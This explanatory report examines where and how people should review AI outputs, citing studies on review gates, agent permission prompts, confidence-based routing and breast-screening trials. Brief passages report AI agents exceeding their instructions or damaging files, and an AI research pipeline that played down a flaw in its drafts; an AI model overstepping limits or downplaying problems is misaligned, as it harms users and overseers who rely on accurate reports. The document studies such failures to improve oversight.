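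Seeing the formula's recommendation did not measurably change the judge's error rate. The judge agreed with the formula in about 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation and about 76% after seeing it. But the court would have demanded cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did if it had simply followed the formula or Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same facts. In this court, the judge's decisions were better than automatic ones, at least for people who would have stayed out of trouble.

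The comparison again depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the outcome to avoid is new violent crime, the researchers' data favour the judge when an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit such a crime. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data favour neither.

These are interim results, and field evidence of this kind is hard to collect. D'Amour (2025) gives an example in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. If a loan officer rejects an applicant whom the AI would have accepted, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. For the same reason, Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the formula would have done on its own.

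D'Amour also notes that people may use unrecorded information. A judge sees the defendant and hears the lawyers, whereas the formula uses only nine facts. An insurance handler may know that a local garage always misdates its invoices, or may be able to ring the customer. In the chest X-ray data, clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone, but the gap was smaller when they also had the patient's history. The change in the gap is too small to rule out chance.

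Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put this in mathematical terms. Let *v* be the amount by which a source of information reduces expected losses when someone makes the best possible use of it. If *H* is what the reviewer knows and *A* is what the AI provides, applying their definition to a review step gives her potential contribution as

*v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*)

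The most a reviewer could add to the final result is never negative, because she could always ignore what she knows and approve the AI's draft. It is close to zero if she has only evidence that the AI has already used well. Her actual contribution is lower than this maximum if she combines her knowledge with the draft badly, and it can then be negative.

The model centres on one common mistake, treating the AI's answer as independent of one's own when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose the AI refuses a claim because the invoice is dated outside the period of cover. The handler sees the same date on the invoice and feels doubly sure, but both have relied on one document, which the garage may have misdated.

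The model predicts that when a person and an AI share little evidence, the combination does best until the AI becomes much stronger. When they share most of their evidence, the combination is never best, and the organisation should leave the decision to whichever is better alone. In either case, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way.

A reviewer who makes different mistakes from the AI can also add value, even without extra information. Edakoth and colleagues note that people can notice scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. The four algorithms in their study were about equally accurate, yet at the strictest setting the share of false matches that volunteers missed was almost twice as high for one algorithm as for another. An insurer choosing between two models with the same error rate should therefore find out which model's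 errors its handlers are better at catching.

The case for a human reviewer is clearest where the AI is weak at the task. Khosravi and Huo cite a programming benchmark designed for collaboration, on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89% and the two together 31.11%. But the benefit of adding a person can disappear with the next model, so an organisation that justifies its review step this way needs to keep testing how well the AI performs alone.

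### Advice is not the same as a gate

Most of this research isn't about review steps. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person received the AI's input and then made the decision. The trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed also concern advice to someone who makes the final decision. In a review step, the AI has already produced a decision, and the reviewer has to find a reason to change it. Because approving a decision is easier than rewriting it, the reviewer may spoil fewer correct decisions but may also catch fewer wrong ones.

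The limited evidence on this point doesn't favour using human review as a gate. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. Teams of clinicians and AI did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Complementarity was again rarer than expected.

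The objection is stronger when it concerns what researchers measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from combining people and AI, but researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom what happened to patients. A reviewer who notices a systematic fault and has the system stopped may prevent hundreds of errors, but an experiment that scores each case separately would not count them.

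Experiments also give people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together scored slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), but without it they scored worse (−0.17). The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

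The estimates with feedback are uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. Lack of feedback is still a plausible reason why people in these experiments overruled the AI so badly, because most of them never found out when they had been wrong. A claims handler will not find out either unless the insurer audits a sample of her cases and shows her the results.

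## At what point in the process should the review come?

To produce a claim decision, the insurer's AI identifies the customer's policy, works out which clauses apply, calculates the sum due and writes the letter. So far the handler has read only the finished draft, but the company could move her review earlier or later. The timing affects which errors she can see, how much work a correction undoes and whether the mistake has already harmed a customer.

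| Position | What the reviewer sees | Cost of a correction | Delay | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended method, but no results | Low, since nobody has built on it | Work waits to start | No harm yet |
| Intermediate result | One step, with its sources close at hand | That step and whatever depends on it | A wait at each checkpoint | No harm yet |
| Finished output before release | The whole product, but not always how the AI made it | Up to the whole job | One wait at the end | No harm yet |
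| Single action of an AI agent | One command, often without its effects | Low if the reviewer blocks it | Many short interruptions | No harm yet from that action |
| Audit after release | The output and sometimes its consequences | New work plus compensation | None | Sometimes |
| Appeal by the person affected | The case, plus facts that person adds | New work, compensation and the appeal itself | None before release, but the person affected waits for a remedy | Often only in part |

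Amazon Web Services' guidance *RAIUC04-BP02 Identify human oversight opportunities* recommends human review where quality is hard to judge or where decisions are consequential. These can be different points in the process. At the insurer, a wrong choice of policy is hardest to spot in the finished letter, but it has no consequences until the letter goes out.

### An example with two gates

Suppose, in this invented example, that a firm uses AI to write 100 reports. Ten have a flawed plan, such as a comparison that can't answer the client's question. Another ten have a sound plan but a flaw in execution, such as a wrong figure. Each review takes an hour and catches 70% of the flaws visible at that point. A flawed plan takes one hour to fix before the work starts and 20 hours afterwards, because someone has to redo most of the report. A flaw in execution takes two hours to fix.

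| Review | Hours reviewing | Hours fixing | Total hours | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 100 | 7 | 107 | 13 |
| Finished report only | 100 | 154 | 254 | 6 |
| Both | 200 | 63 | 263 | about 4 |

Plan review takes little time, but it can't catch flaws introduced after the plan is reviewed. Final review can catch flaws in both the plan and the work, but the firm then spends 140 hours redoing seven reports. Adding plan review to final review takes 107 hours and avoids 98 hours of late repairs, so the firm removes about two more flaws for nine extra hours.

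This result depends heavily on how long late repairs take. If fixing a flawed plan late takes more than about 22 hours, two gates take less time than final review alone. But an AI can often rewrite a report in minutes, so a late repair might need only two hours of a person's time. Final review alone would then take 128 hours and both gates 225, so the firm would spend 97 extra hours to remove the same two flaws. An early gate is easier to justify if people have to carry out the plan, for example by interviewing customers or running a laboratory test. Short plans also make it easier to justify. If each plan took 15 minutes to review and late repairs still took 20 hours, both gates would take 188 hours, compared with 254 for final review alone.

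### Early errors become harder to see

The example assumes that a flawed plan is as easy to spot in a finished report as in the plan itself. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a similar assumption on a chain of four AI agents that research, analyse, write up and edit answers about companies' finances. They planted 346 wrong figures after the first stage. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the sources, flagged 72% of them at that stage but only 51% in the final text. For a program that compared figures with the sources, the share fell from 92% to 67%.

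In one example, the first agent gets a company's costs wrong. The second uses the false figure to calculate a percentage increase, and the third attributes the increase to supply problems. A reader who doubts the explanation has to work backwards through the calculation to find the original mistake.

Singh and Pawar also ran the same numerical check either after every agent or only at the end. With checks after every agent, 16% of the planted errors survived, compared with 58% with a check only at the end. The first check caught 75% of the errors that it could have caught, and the last caught 11%. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because nobody could correct the errors that the end check reported. Even when an early check caught an error, in about a third of cases the next agent left out the wrong figure without putting in the right one.

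Some early errors leave almost no trace in the finished work. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage AI system for systematic reviews, which collect and combine the existing studies on a question. If the AI wrongly discards a study during screening, the later stages proceed without it, and readers of the final review see only the studies that remain. If each stage were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, only about 60% of reviews would get through all ten without an error. The system's developers think this estimate is too pessimistic, partly because people can correct errors at five checkpoints, but they have not yet tested whether those checkpoints improve accuracy.

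If the reviewer in the example caught only 35% of flawed plans in finished reports, final review alone would leave nine or ten flaws, while both gates would leave about five. The plan gate would then remove more than twice as many additional flaws as in the original example.

At the insurer, much of the plan is the same for all 1,000 drafts. If the AI works from a written summary of each policy's exclusions, a specialist who spends a day checking those summaries could prevent the same wrong refusal in dozens of files. But she would not catch an invoice that the AI misreads the following week.

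### Three gates in a research pipeline

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human approval at several points in an AI system for social science research. The system proposes a question, designs a study, analyses a dataset and drafts a paper. A person has to approve the question, then the strategy for distinguishing cause from correlation, and finally publication. The first two approvals are meant to come before the person sees the final estimates, so that an attractive result can't influence those decisions. The researchers compare this to pre-registration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see their results.

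In the version with gates, a language model did the reasoning while fixed code prepared the data and calculated the estimates. In the other version, the same model also wrote the code for those steps, and no human approved the work between stages. Each version ran 100 times, 25 on each of four datasets. Three experts, who did not know which version had produced each result, looked for critical failures such as questions the data couldn't answer, unsupported causal claims and invented references.

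The failure rate was 72% without gates and 16% with them. The gap was widest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China (88% against 16%), which appears in far fewer publications than the other datasets. It was narrowest for a modern survey of older Chinese adults (64% against 20%). This fits the researchers' prediction that gates help most with material unfamiliar to the model, although they could not observe its training data.

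In one run, the AI proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. The question passed the first gate. The method works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme, and an automatic test showed that their trends had differed before the scheme began. In early drafts, the AI played this down and suggested restricting the sample. After further rounds of AI criticism, it acknowledged in the drafts that the problem was serious, and the person at the last gate refused publication.

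The person who approved the question couldn't have known about this problem, because the AI had not yet analysed the data. But the test result was available at the second stage, and the project still went on to a full draft. This wasted little time or money, because a run took less than half an hour and cost about a dollar in computing. The same delay would be expensive in a project that depends on months of fieldwork.

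The 16% figure makes the gates look better than they were, because the researchers counted a refusal to publish as a success for stopping a flawed paper. By that rule, a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. The version without gates had no way to refuse. In the experts' ratings, 35% of the runs with gates lacked a credible causal strategy, compared with 69% of those without. If every run that lacked one counted as a failure, the failure rate with gates would be at least 35%, still about half the rate without them.

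The main comparison also changed the gates and the code at the same time. To separate their effects, the researchers made another 80 runs on two of the datasets, bringing the total to 280. Each combination had 20 runs:

| Failure rate | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

With fixed code, the gates made a difference of three failures in 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Across both kinds of code, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 without, which suggests that gates help but isn't conclusive. The evidence that fixed code helps is stronger, since 11 of 40 runs failed with it and 23 of 40 without. All three gates were either on or off together, so we can't tell from the experiment which position mattered most. There is also no data on how long people spent at each gate.

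Zhu and colleagues also model how a researcher should divide her time between a gate at one particular stage and general supervision of the whole project. The best share of time for the gate is

λ = ln(χ*ng*/*o*) / *g*

Here *n* is the number of alternatives the AI produces at that stage, and χ is higher when they are more alike. The productivity of the researcher's time is *g* at the gate and *o* in general supervision. If χ*ng* is no larger than *o*, the stage should have no gate. The model assumes that each extra alternative adds to the work of coordinating the project and that time at the gate reduces that work. The experiment did not measure these quantities, so an organisation can't yet use the formula to decide where to put a gate.

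### Reviewing finished work before release

One advantage of late review is that the reviewer doesn't have to be present while the AI works. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this at Google DeepMind. Their AI interviewed patients by text chat but was instructed to give no diagnosis or personal advice. It then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later read these alongside the transcript, edited them if necessary, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

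Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rules. The overseeing physicians did not know who conducted each interview. They accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, compared with 80% for the early-career physicians. Overseeing the AI took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, although the consultation time comes from an earlier study.

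The edits brought no clear benefit. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. The AI's first-choice diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, which left few for the overseers to correct. The overseers did consistently correct details the AI had made up. The researchers suspect that the usual standards for judging clinical notes may not suit AI-written ones, so the ratings may not capture the full value of the edits.

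A physician who reviews the AI's interview with a patient after it ends can notice a missing question in the transcript, but to get the answer she has to contact the patient or request another consultation. The AI covered 64% of the warning signs on the scenario writers' lists, which was more than either human group but still left gaps. When interviewed, the overseeing physicians said they wanted more flexible ways to follow up with patients.

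The telehealth platform Alan has doctors review its chatbot's replies closer to the time of the conversation. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a doctor has to rate every reply by the chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The doctor can therefore ask a question Mo missed while the patient may still be online, but Alan has to keep doctors available whenever patients use the chatbot.

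### The Amazon case

A reviewer can also miss an error because its source is outside the work she is reviewing. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents within a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon would require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that an internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes.

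Amazon disputes this account and calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It acknowledges that AI tools were involved in one incident, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents that complicate Amazon's account. One initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. In another, a senior vice president announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. According to NDTV, this temporary policy covered roughly 335 systems. Amazon therefore seems to have tightened some of its checks, but whether the reported sign-off rule ever existed is still disputed.

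If Amazon is right about the cause, such a rule might not have prevented the incident. An engineer who reads an AI's advice and then acts on it may not count as submitting AI-assisted code. A senior engineer reviewing the change might have seen a correct implementation of the wrong advice, and she would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date to spot the error. Checking the wiki before an AI tool could draw on it would have addressed the error at its source.

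Another option is to require review at the point where a change can do damage. After a separate incident at its cloud business, which it attributes to a misconfigured access role, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, whether or not an AI is involved. Amazon also says that in the retail incident, its own systems let one engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have. Technical limits on how far an error can spread would help even when a reviewer misses it.

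### Approving an agent's actions one by one

An AI agent takes actions as it works, such as editing files, running commands or sending data, so it can do damage long before there is a finished product to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 agent products and found that most ask for approval of single commands or calls. The coding agent Devin instead asks users to approve a plan and later the proposed code change.

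Requiring approval before each action can prevent irreversible harm, but only if the user is attentive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful user would accept nearly all of them too, so these rates alone don't show that users are careless.

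Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it let through.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with approval becoming a habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

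The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch either, since a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another. But it suggests that people think harder about what an agent should do than about whether it may run one more command.

Permission requests often leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the permission request showed the user a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone. Its participants also described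 agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the participants had asked. A user who judges each action separately may not notice that the agent has gone beyond the task.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reduced the number of approval requests from its coding agent, Codex. In a sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach. Under manual approval, the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Instead, a separate AI reviewed them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Answering all 720 requests at 30 seconds each would take a person six hours, while spending ten minutes on each of the three would take half an hour.

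Automated checks miss things too. Anthropic found that an earlier version of its check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Whether an action can be reversed is a useful guide to when a person should review it. Claude Code's automated mode lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, because users can review those edits later through version control, which keeps a history of changes. Commands that could delete shared data get closer scrutiny before they run. At the insurer, an agent could look up policies and draft letters without review, but would need a person's approval before sending a payment or a refusal.

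People can also supervise an agent without approving its actions. A study by Anthropic, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often. This works if the user notices a problem before the agent does something that an interruption can't undo, such as deleting a database.

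### Audits and appeals

An audit doesn't delay decisions, but it comes after an error has taken effect. Vedadi and colleagues note that some clinics require a physician to co-sign a nurse practitioner's prescriptions, while others have written agreements under which the physician audits prescriptions or patient charts. Co-signing can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient takes it. An audit may come too late for that patient, but it can show that the nurse practitioner needs guidance on a particular drug.

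Suppose the insurer audits a random 100 of its 1,000 weekly decisions, 20 of which are wrong, and the auditor misses nothing. On average, she finds two errors and the other 18 go uncorrected. But she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If all 20 come from misreading the same clause, one may be enough for the company to search for the rest, pay the customers it wrongly refused and correct the AI's instructions. If they come from 20 unrelated misreadings, finding one gives her little help in finding the others.

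An appeal can bring in information that no earlier reviewer had. For example, an AI may refuse a car insurance claim because of the date on an invoice, when the customer has a message from the garage confirming that the date is wrong. The insurer can then pay, but the customer may already have borrowed money for the repair or gone without a car for a month.

Appeals also reveal only some of the errors. Suppose 12 of the week's 20 wrong decisions are refusals and eight are overpayments. If a third of the wrongly refused customers appeal, the insurer hears about four of the 20 errors. The other wrongly refused customers may not realise the decision was wrong or may not have time to challenge it, and overpaid customers have little reason to complain. The number of appeals is therefore a poor guide to the insurer's error rate.

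## Which outputs should a person look at?

An insurer with limited reviewer time can have its reviewers check every draft briefly or check some drafts more closely. It might pick the drafts where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm, the drafts the AI marks as uncertain, or a random sample. The choice matters because errors are rarely spread evenly across drafts.

Suppose 800 of the insurer's 1,000 weekly drafts are about routine claims, such as a cracked phone screen, and the AI gets 0.5% of these wrong. The other 200 are about complex claims, such as water damage covered by two policies, and the AI gets 8% of these wrong. That makes 4 errors among the routine claims and 16 among the complex ones, so the overall error rate is still 2%.

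### How long a draft is worth checking

Lijo's model of checking can also show how to divide a reviewer's time between different kinds of draft. It builds on the work of the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who in the 1940s and 1950s studied how best to search for a hidden target. Koopman showed that a searcher should look only where the target is likely enough to be, and should search each of those places until the chance that she missed it there is the same for all of them.

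For a reviewer, the hidden target is an error in a draft. After she has checked a draft for *V* minutes, the chance that it contains an error she hasn't found is *q*e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is again the average time it takes to find one. If there is such an error, another minute finds it with a probability of about 1/κ and saves *c* − *R* minutes, the cost of an escaped error less the cost of a repair. She should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute:

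*q*e^(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*)/κ = 1

At that point, the chance of an undetected error has fallen to κ/(*c* − *R*), which is also the threshold for whether checking is worth starting. In Lijo's example, it was about 0.85%.

The routine claims are below the threshold from the start, so on these figures nobody should check them. The reviewer should spend about 11 minutes, or 5 × ln(8/0.85), on each complex claim. The table compares this rule with three others. Its last column assumes that the reviewer also spoils 1% of the correct drafts she reads, an effect that Lijo's model leaves out.

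| Rule | Minutes per reviewed draft | Hours a week | Escaped errors | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | – | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Review all 1,000 drafts alike | 4.3 | 72 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Review the 200 complex claims | 11.2 | 37 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Review 200 drafts at random | 11.2 | 37 | 16.4 | 2.0 |

Reviewing only the complex claims takes about half as long as reviewing everything and lets fewer errors through. When the handler treats all drafts alike, she spends 57 of her 72 hours on routine claims and finds two or three errors there. She can also introduce errors into the 796 routine drafts that were already correct. Including errors introduced during review, full review leaves about 18 wrong decisions, while reviewing only the complex claims leaves between seven and eight.

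The model implies that a better AI, in Lijo's words, "makes the work faster, not cleaner" until its error rate drops below the threshold. If the AI's error rate on complex claims fell from 8% to 4%, the handler should spend about three and a half minutes less on each claim, saving almost 12 hours a week. But she would stop at the same threshold, so 1.7 errors would still escape from the 200 complex claims. Making errors easier to find improves quality as well as speed. If links to the right page of the policy halved κ, the handler would need only about seven minutes per complex claim, and about 0.8 errors would escape.

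### Stakes and error rates

Under a rule based on stakes, a person reviews a draft if a mistake in it would do serious harm. In the model, this means that *c* differs between claims. At an error rate of 0.5%, a routine claim is worth checking only if an escaped error would cause more than about 17 hours of work and hardship. Wrongly refusing a family whose house has burned down might cause 100 hours. Such a claim is worth checking if the error rate is above about 0.08%, and even if the AI were wrong only 0.5% of the time, the refusal would justify nine minutes of review.

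The size of the payment is therefore a poor guide by itself to which claims a person should review. The AI may almost never get a large, simple payment wrong, but it may refuse a small claim because of a clause it often misreads. For each kind of claim, an insurer needs to estimate how often the AI makes errors and how much harm an error would do.

Those estimates will be imperfect, and mistakes in one direction cost more than in the other. If the handler believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is, but still high enough to be worth checking, her loss per draft is

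κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes, including the time other people spend on the extra errors. Suppose she thinks the AI gets 2% of complex claims wrong, when the true figure is 8%. Then *m* is 4, nearly seven errors escape instead of 1.7, and the loss comes to about 27 hours a week. If she overestimates the error rate by the same factor, she loses only about 11 hours on unnecessary checking. When the insurer is unsure, it should assume that the AI is worse than it looks.

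The model also assumes that a reviewer can always search a little longer and find a little more, which isn't true of every task. Lijo's AI reviewers could look up at most nine lines to check a financial brief, and looking up all nine caught every planted error. When he told them the true error rate, they looked up either every line or none in 96% of reviews. A handler who only has to compare a policy number, a date and a sum can also check everything, so a rule about whether to check may be more useful than a rule about how long to check. A backlog also raises the threshold, because each extra minute of review delays other claims.

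### When the sorting is wrong

The saving in the table depends on knowing which claims are complex. Suppose the insurer's routing rule labels 40 complex claims as routine and 40 routine claims as complex. The handler still reviews 200 drafts for 11 minutes each, but nobody reads the 40 complex claims labelled routine, which contain more than three errors. About 8.4 errors escape in total, almost as many as when she reviews everything, though the review takes half the time. If the rule labels 100 complex claims as routine, more than 12 errors escape.

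More errors could escape if the AI also does the sorting. An AI that overlooks the second policy in a water-damage claim will both draft the wrong decision and classify the claim as routine. Suppose the 40 misfiled claims therefore contain half of the 16 errors. Between 12 and 13 errors then escape, even though the rule has sorted 80% of the complex claims correctly. The insurer can reduce this risk by sorting on facts the AI does not have to interpret, such as the number of policies the customer holds.

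### Reviewing what the AI marks as uncertain

Some insurers have a person review the outputs that the AI marks as uncertain, as Allianz does with pet claims. This could work better than any fixed category because it can pick out the occasional difficult case among routine ones. It would match the rule for complex claims, with the same review time, only if the 200 drafts that the AI marks as least certain contained at least 16 of the 20 errors.

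Whether they do depends on how well the confidence score ranks drafts. Ranking is different from *calibration*, which means that the AI is right about 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Since 98% of the insurer's drafts are right, an AI that gave every draft a confidence of 98% would be perfectly calibrated. But the score would be useless for routing because every draft would have the same one.

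Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested a small language model on more than 10,000 questions, nearly all of which it could answer from a passage of text. When they had the model rate its own confidence, it used only eight different values, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. The ratings were still better calibrated than most of the alternatives.

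A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state worked better. With the cut-off set so that 95% of unreviewed answers would be right, 62% of answers could skip review, and 43% of those left for a person were wrong. The reviewer would see errors often, so she would be less likely to stop expecting them. The classifier did worse on types of questions it had not been trained on, and the model was far smaller than the ones companies now use.

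Larger models can give more useful scores, at least on some tasks. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four models on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors at 1% or less. Ahuja set each cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. When the AI stated no confidence, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to read all the output. When the AI had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the reviewer had to read 49%, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the AI also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but it took nearly twice as long and the limit held in 16 set-ups.

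The average hides large differences between tasks. When the AI summarised long documents, its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right claims from wrong ones. At the insurer, the same AI's confidence score might be useful for the sum on an invoice but not for its account of how an accident happened.

Confidence scores also miss errors that the AI makes without any sign of doubt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should review. For models that tended to give wrong answers confidently, a classifier based on the model's internal state found more errors than any score based on the visible output, whether people reviewed 10% of answers or 30%. With one model, reviewing visibly uncertain answers first caught 16% of the confident errors, while using the classifier alone caught 26%. An insurer that buys access to a model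 through another company usually can't see the model's internal state, so it may not be able to use such a classifier.

### How a change of prompt can empty the queue

A routing rule can stop working even if the AI stays equally accurate. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. She used eight set-ups that a public body might reasonably choose, which differed in details such as the instructions, examples and answer format. Their accuracy, measured against topics assigned by human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

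She then applied the same rule to each, sending an answer to a person if its score was below 0.99. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41%. In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of answers, and 83.6% of the unflagged answers matched the human coding. When the instructions asked the model to reason step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest matched, hardly more than with no routing.

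This happened partly because the score came from the probability of a single piece of the model's text. When the model reasoned first, that piece could come before its final answer. A more careful way of extracting the score might have avoided the problem. But an insurer could make the same mistake when it improves a prompt, and the first visible sign would be a shorter review queue, which managers might welcome. The insurer should therefore retest the routing rule whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the output format.

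Another way to detect uncertainty is to run the AI several times and send a case to a person if the answers differ. In Yorke's study, at least one of the eight set-ups disagreed with the others on 24% of questions. Where all eight agreed, their answer differed from the human coders' on 21% of questions. Some of those questions fit more than one topic, so the human coding isn't always the better answer. But eight versions of the same model can make the same mistake, and a rule based on disagreement won't catch it.

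### When the AI withholds its answer

Routing also affects how people treat the cases they receive. In *selective prediction*, a system can hide an AI's answer when the AI is uncertain and leave the decision to a person. Designers often assume the person will then decide as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians.

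Each clinician read nine real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians chose treatments for three of the patients without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced predictions that were likely to mislead them. The table shows their treatment decisions for the conditions for which the system had identified a potentially harmful prediction.

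| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, and clinicians gave only slightly more unnecessary treatments than they had without AI. But they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked alone. In this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

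The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction was not evidence of whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. They could also see the AI's predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the one with no prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by two points among those who had, although the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

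Real systems would probably do worse in one respect, because no real uncertainty score could hide every wrong prediction. The study's system did so because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. At an insurer, if the AI can't tell whether an invoice is a duplicate and leaves that field blank in its draft, the handler may assume there is no problem. An instruction to compare the invoice with earlier ones would be harder to misread, though the study did not test this.

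### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for routing comes from a Swedish trial in which every case still went to at least one person. In many European countries, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, although most women screened have no cancer. The trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned almost 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the AI also marked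 suspicious areas on the image.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the women's interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the screening missed and some tumours that grew later.

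| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening did not increase them beyond a preset limit of 20%. The data make an increase that large unlikely.

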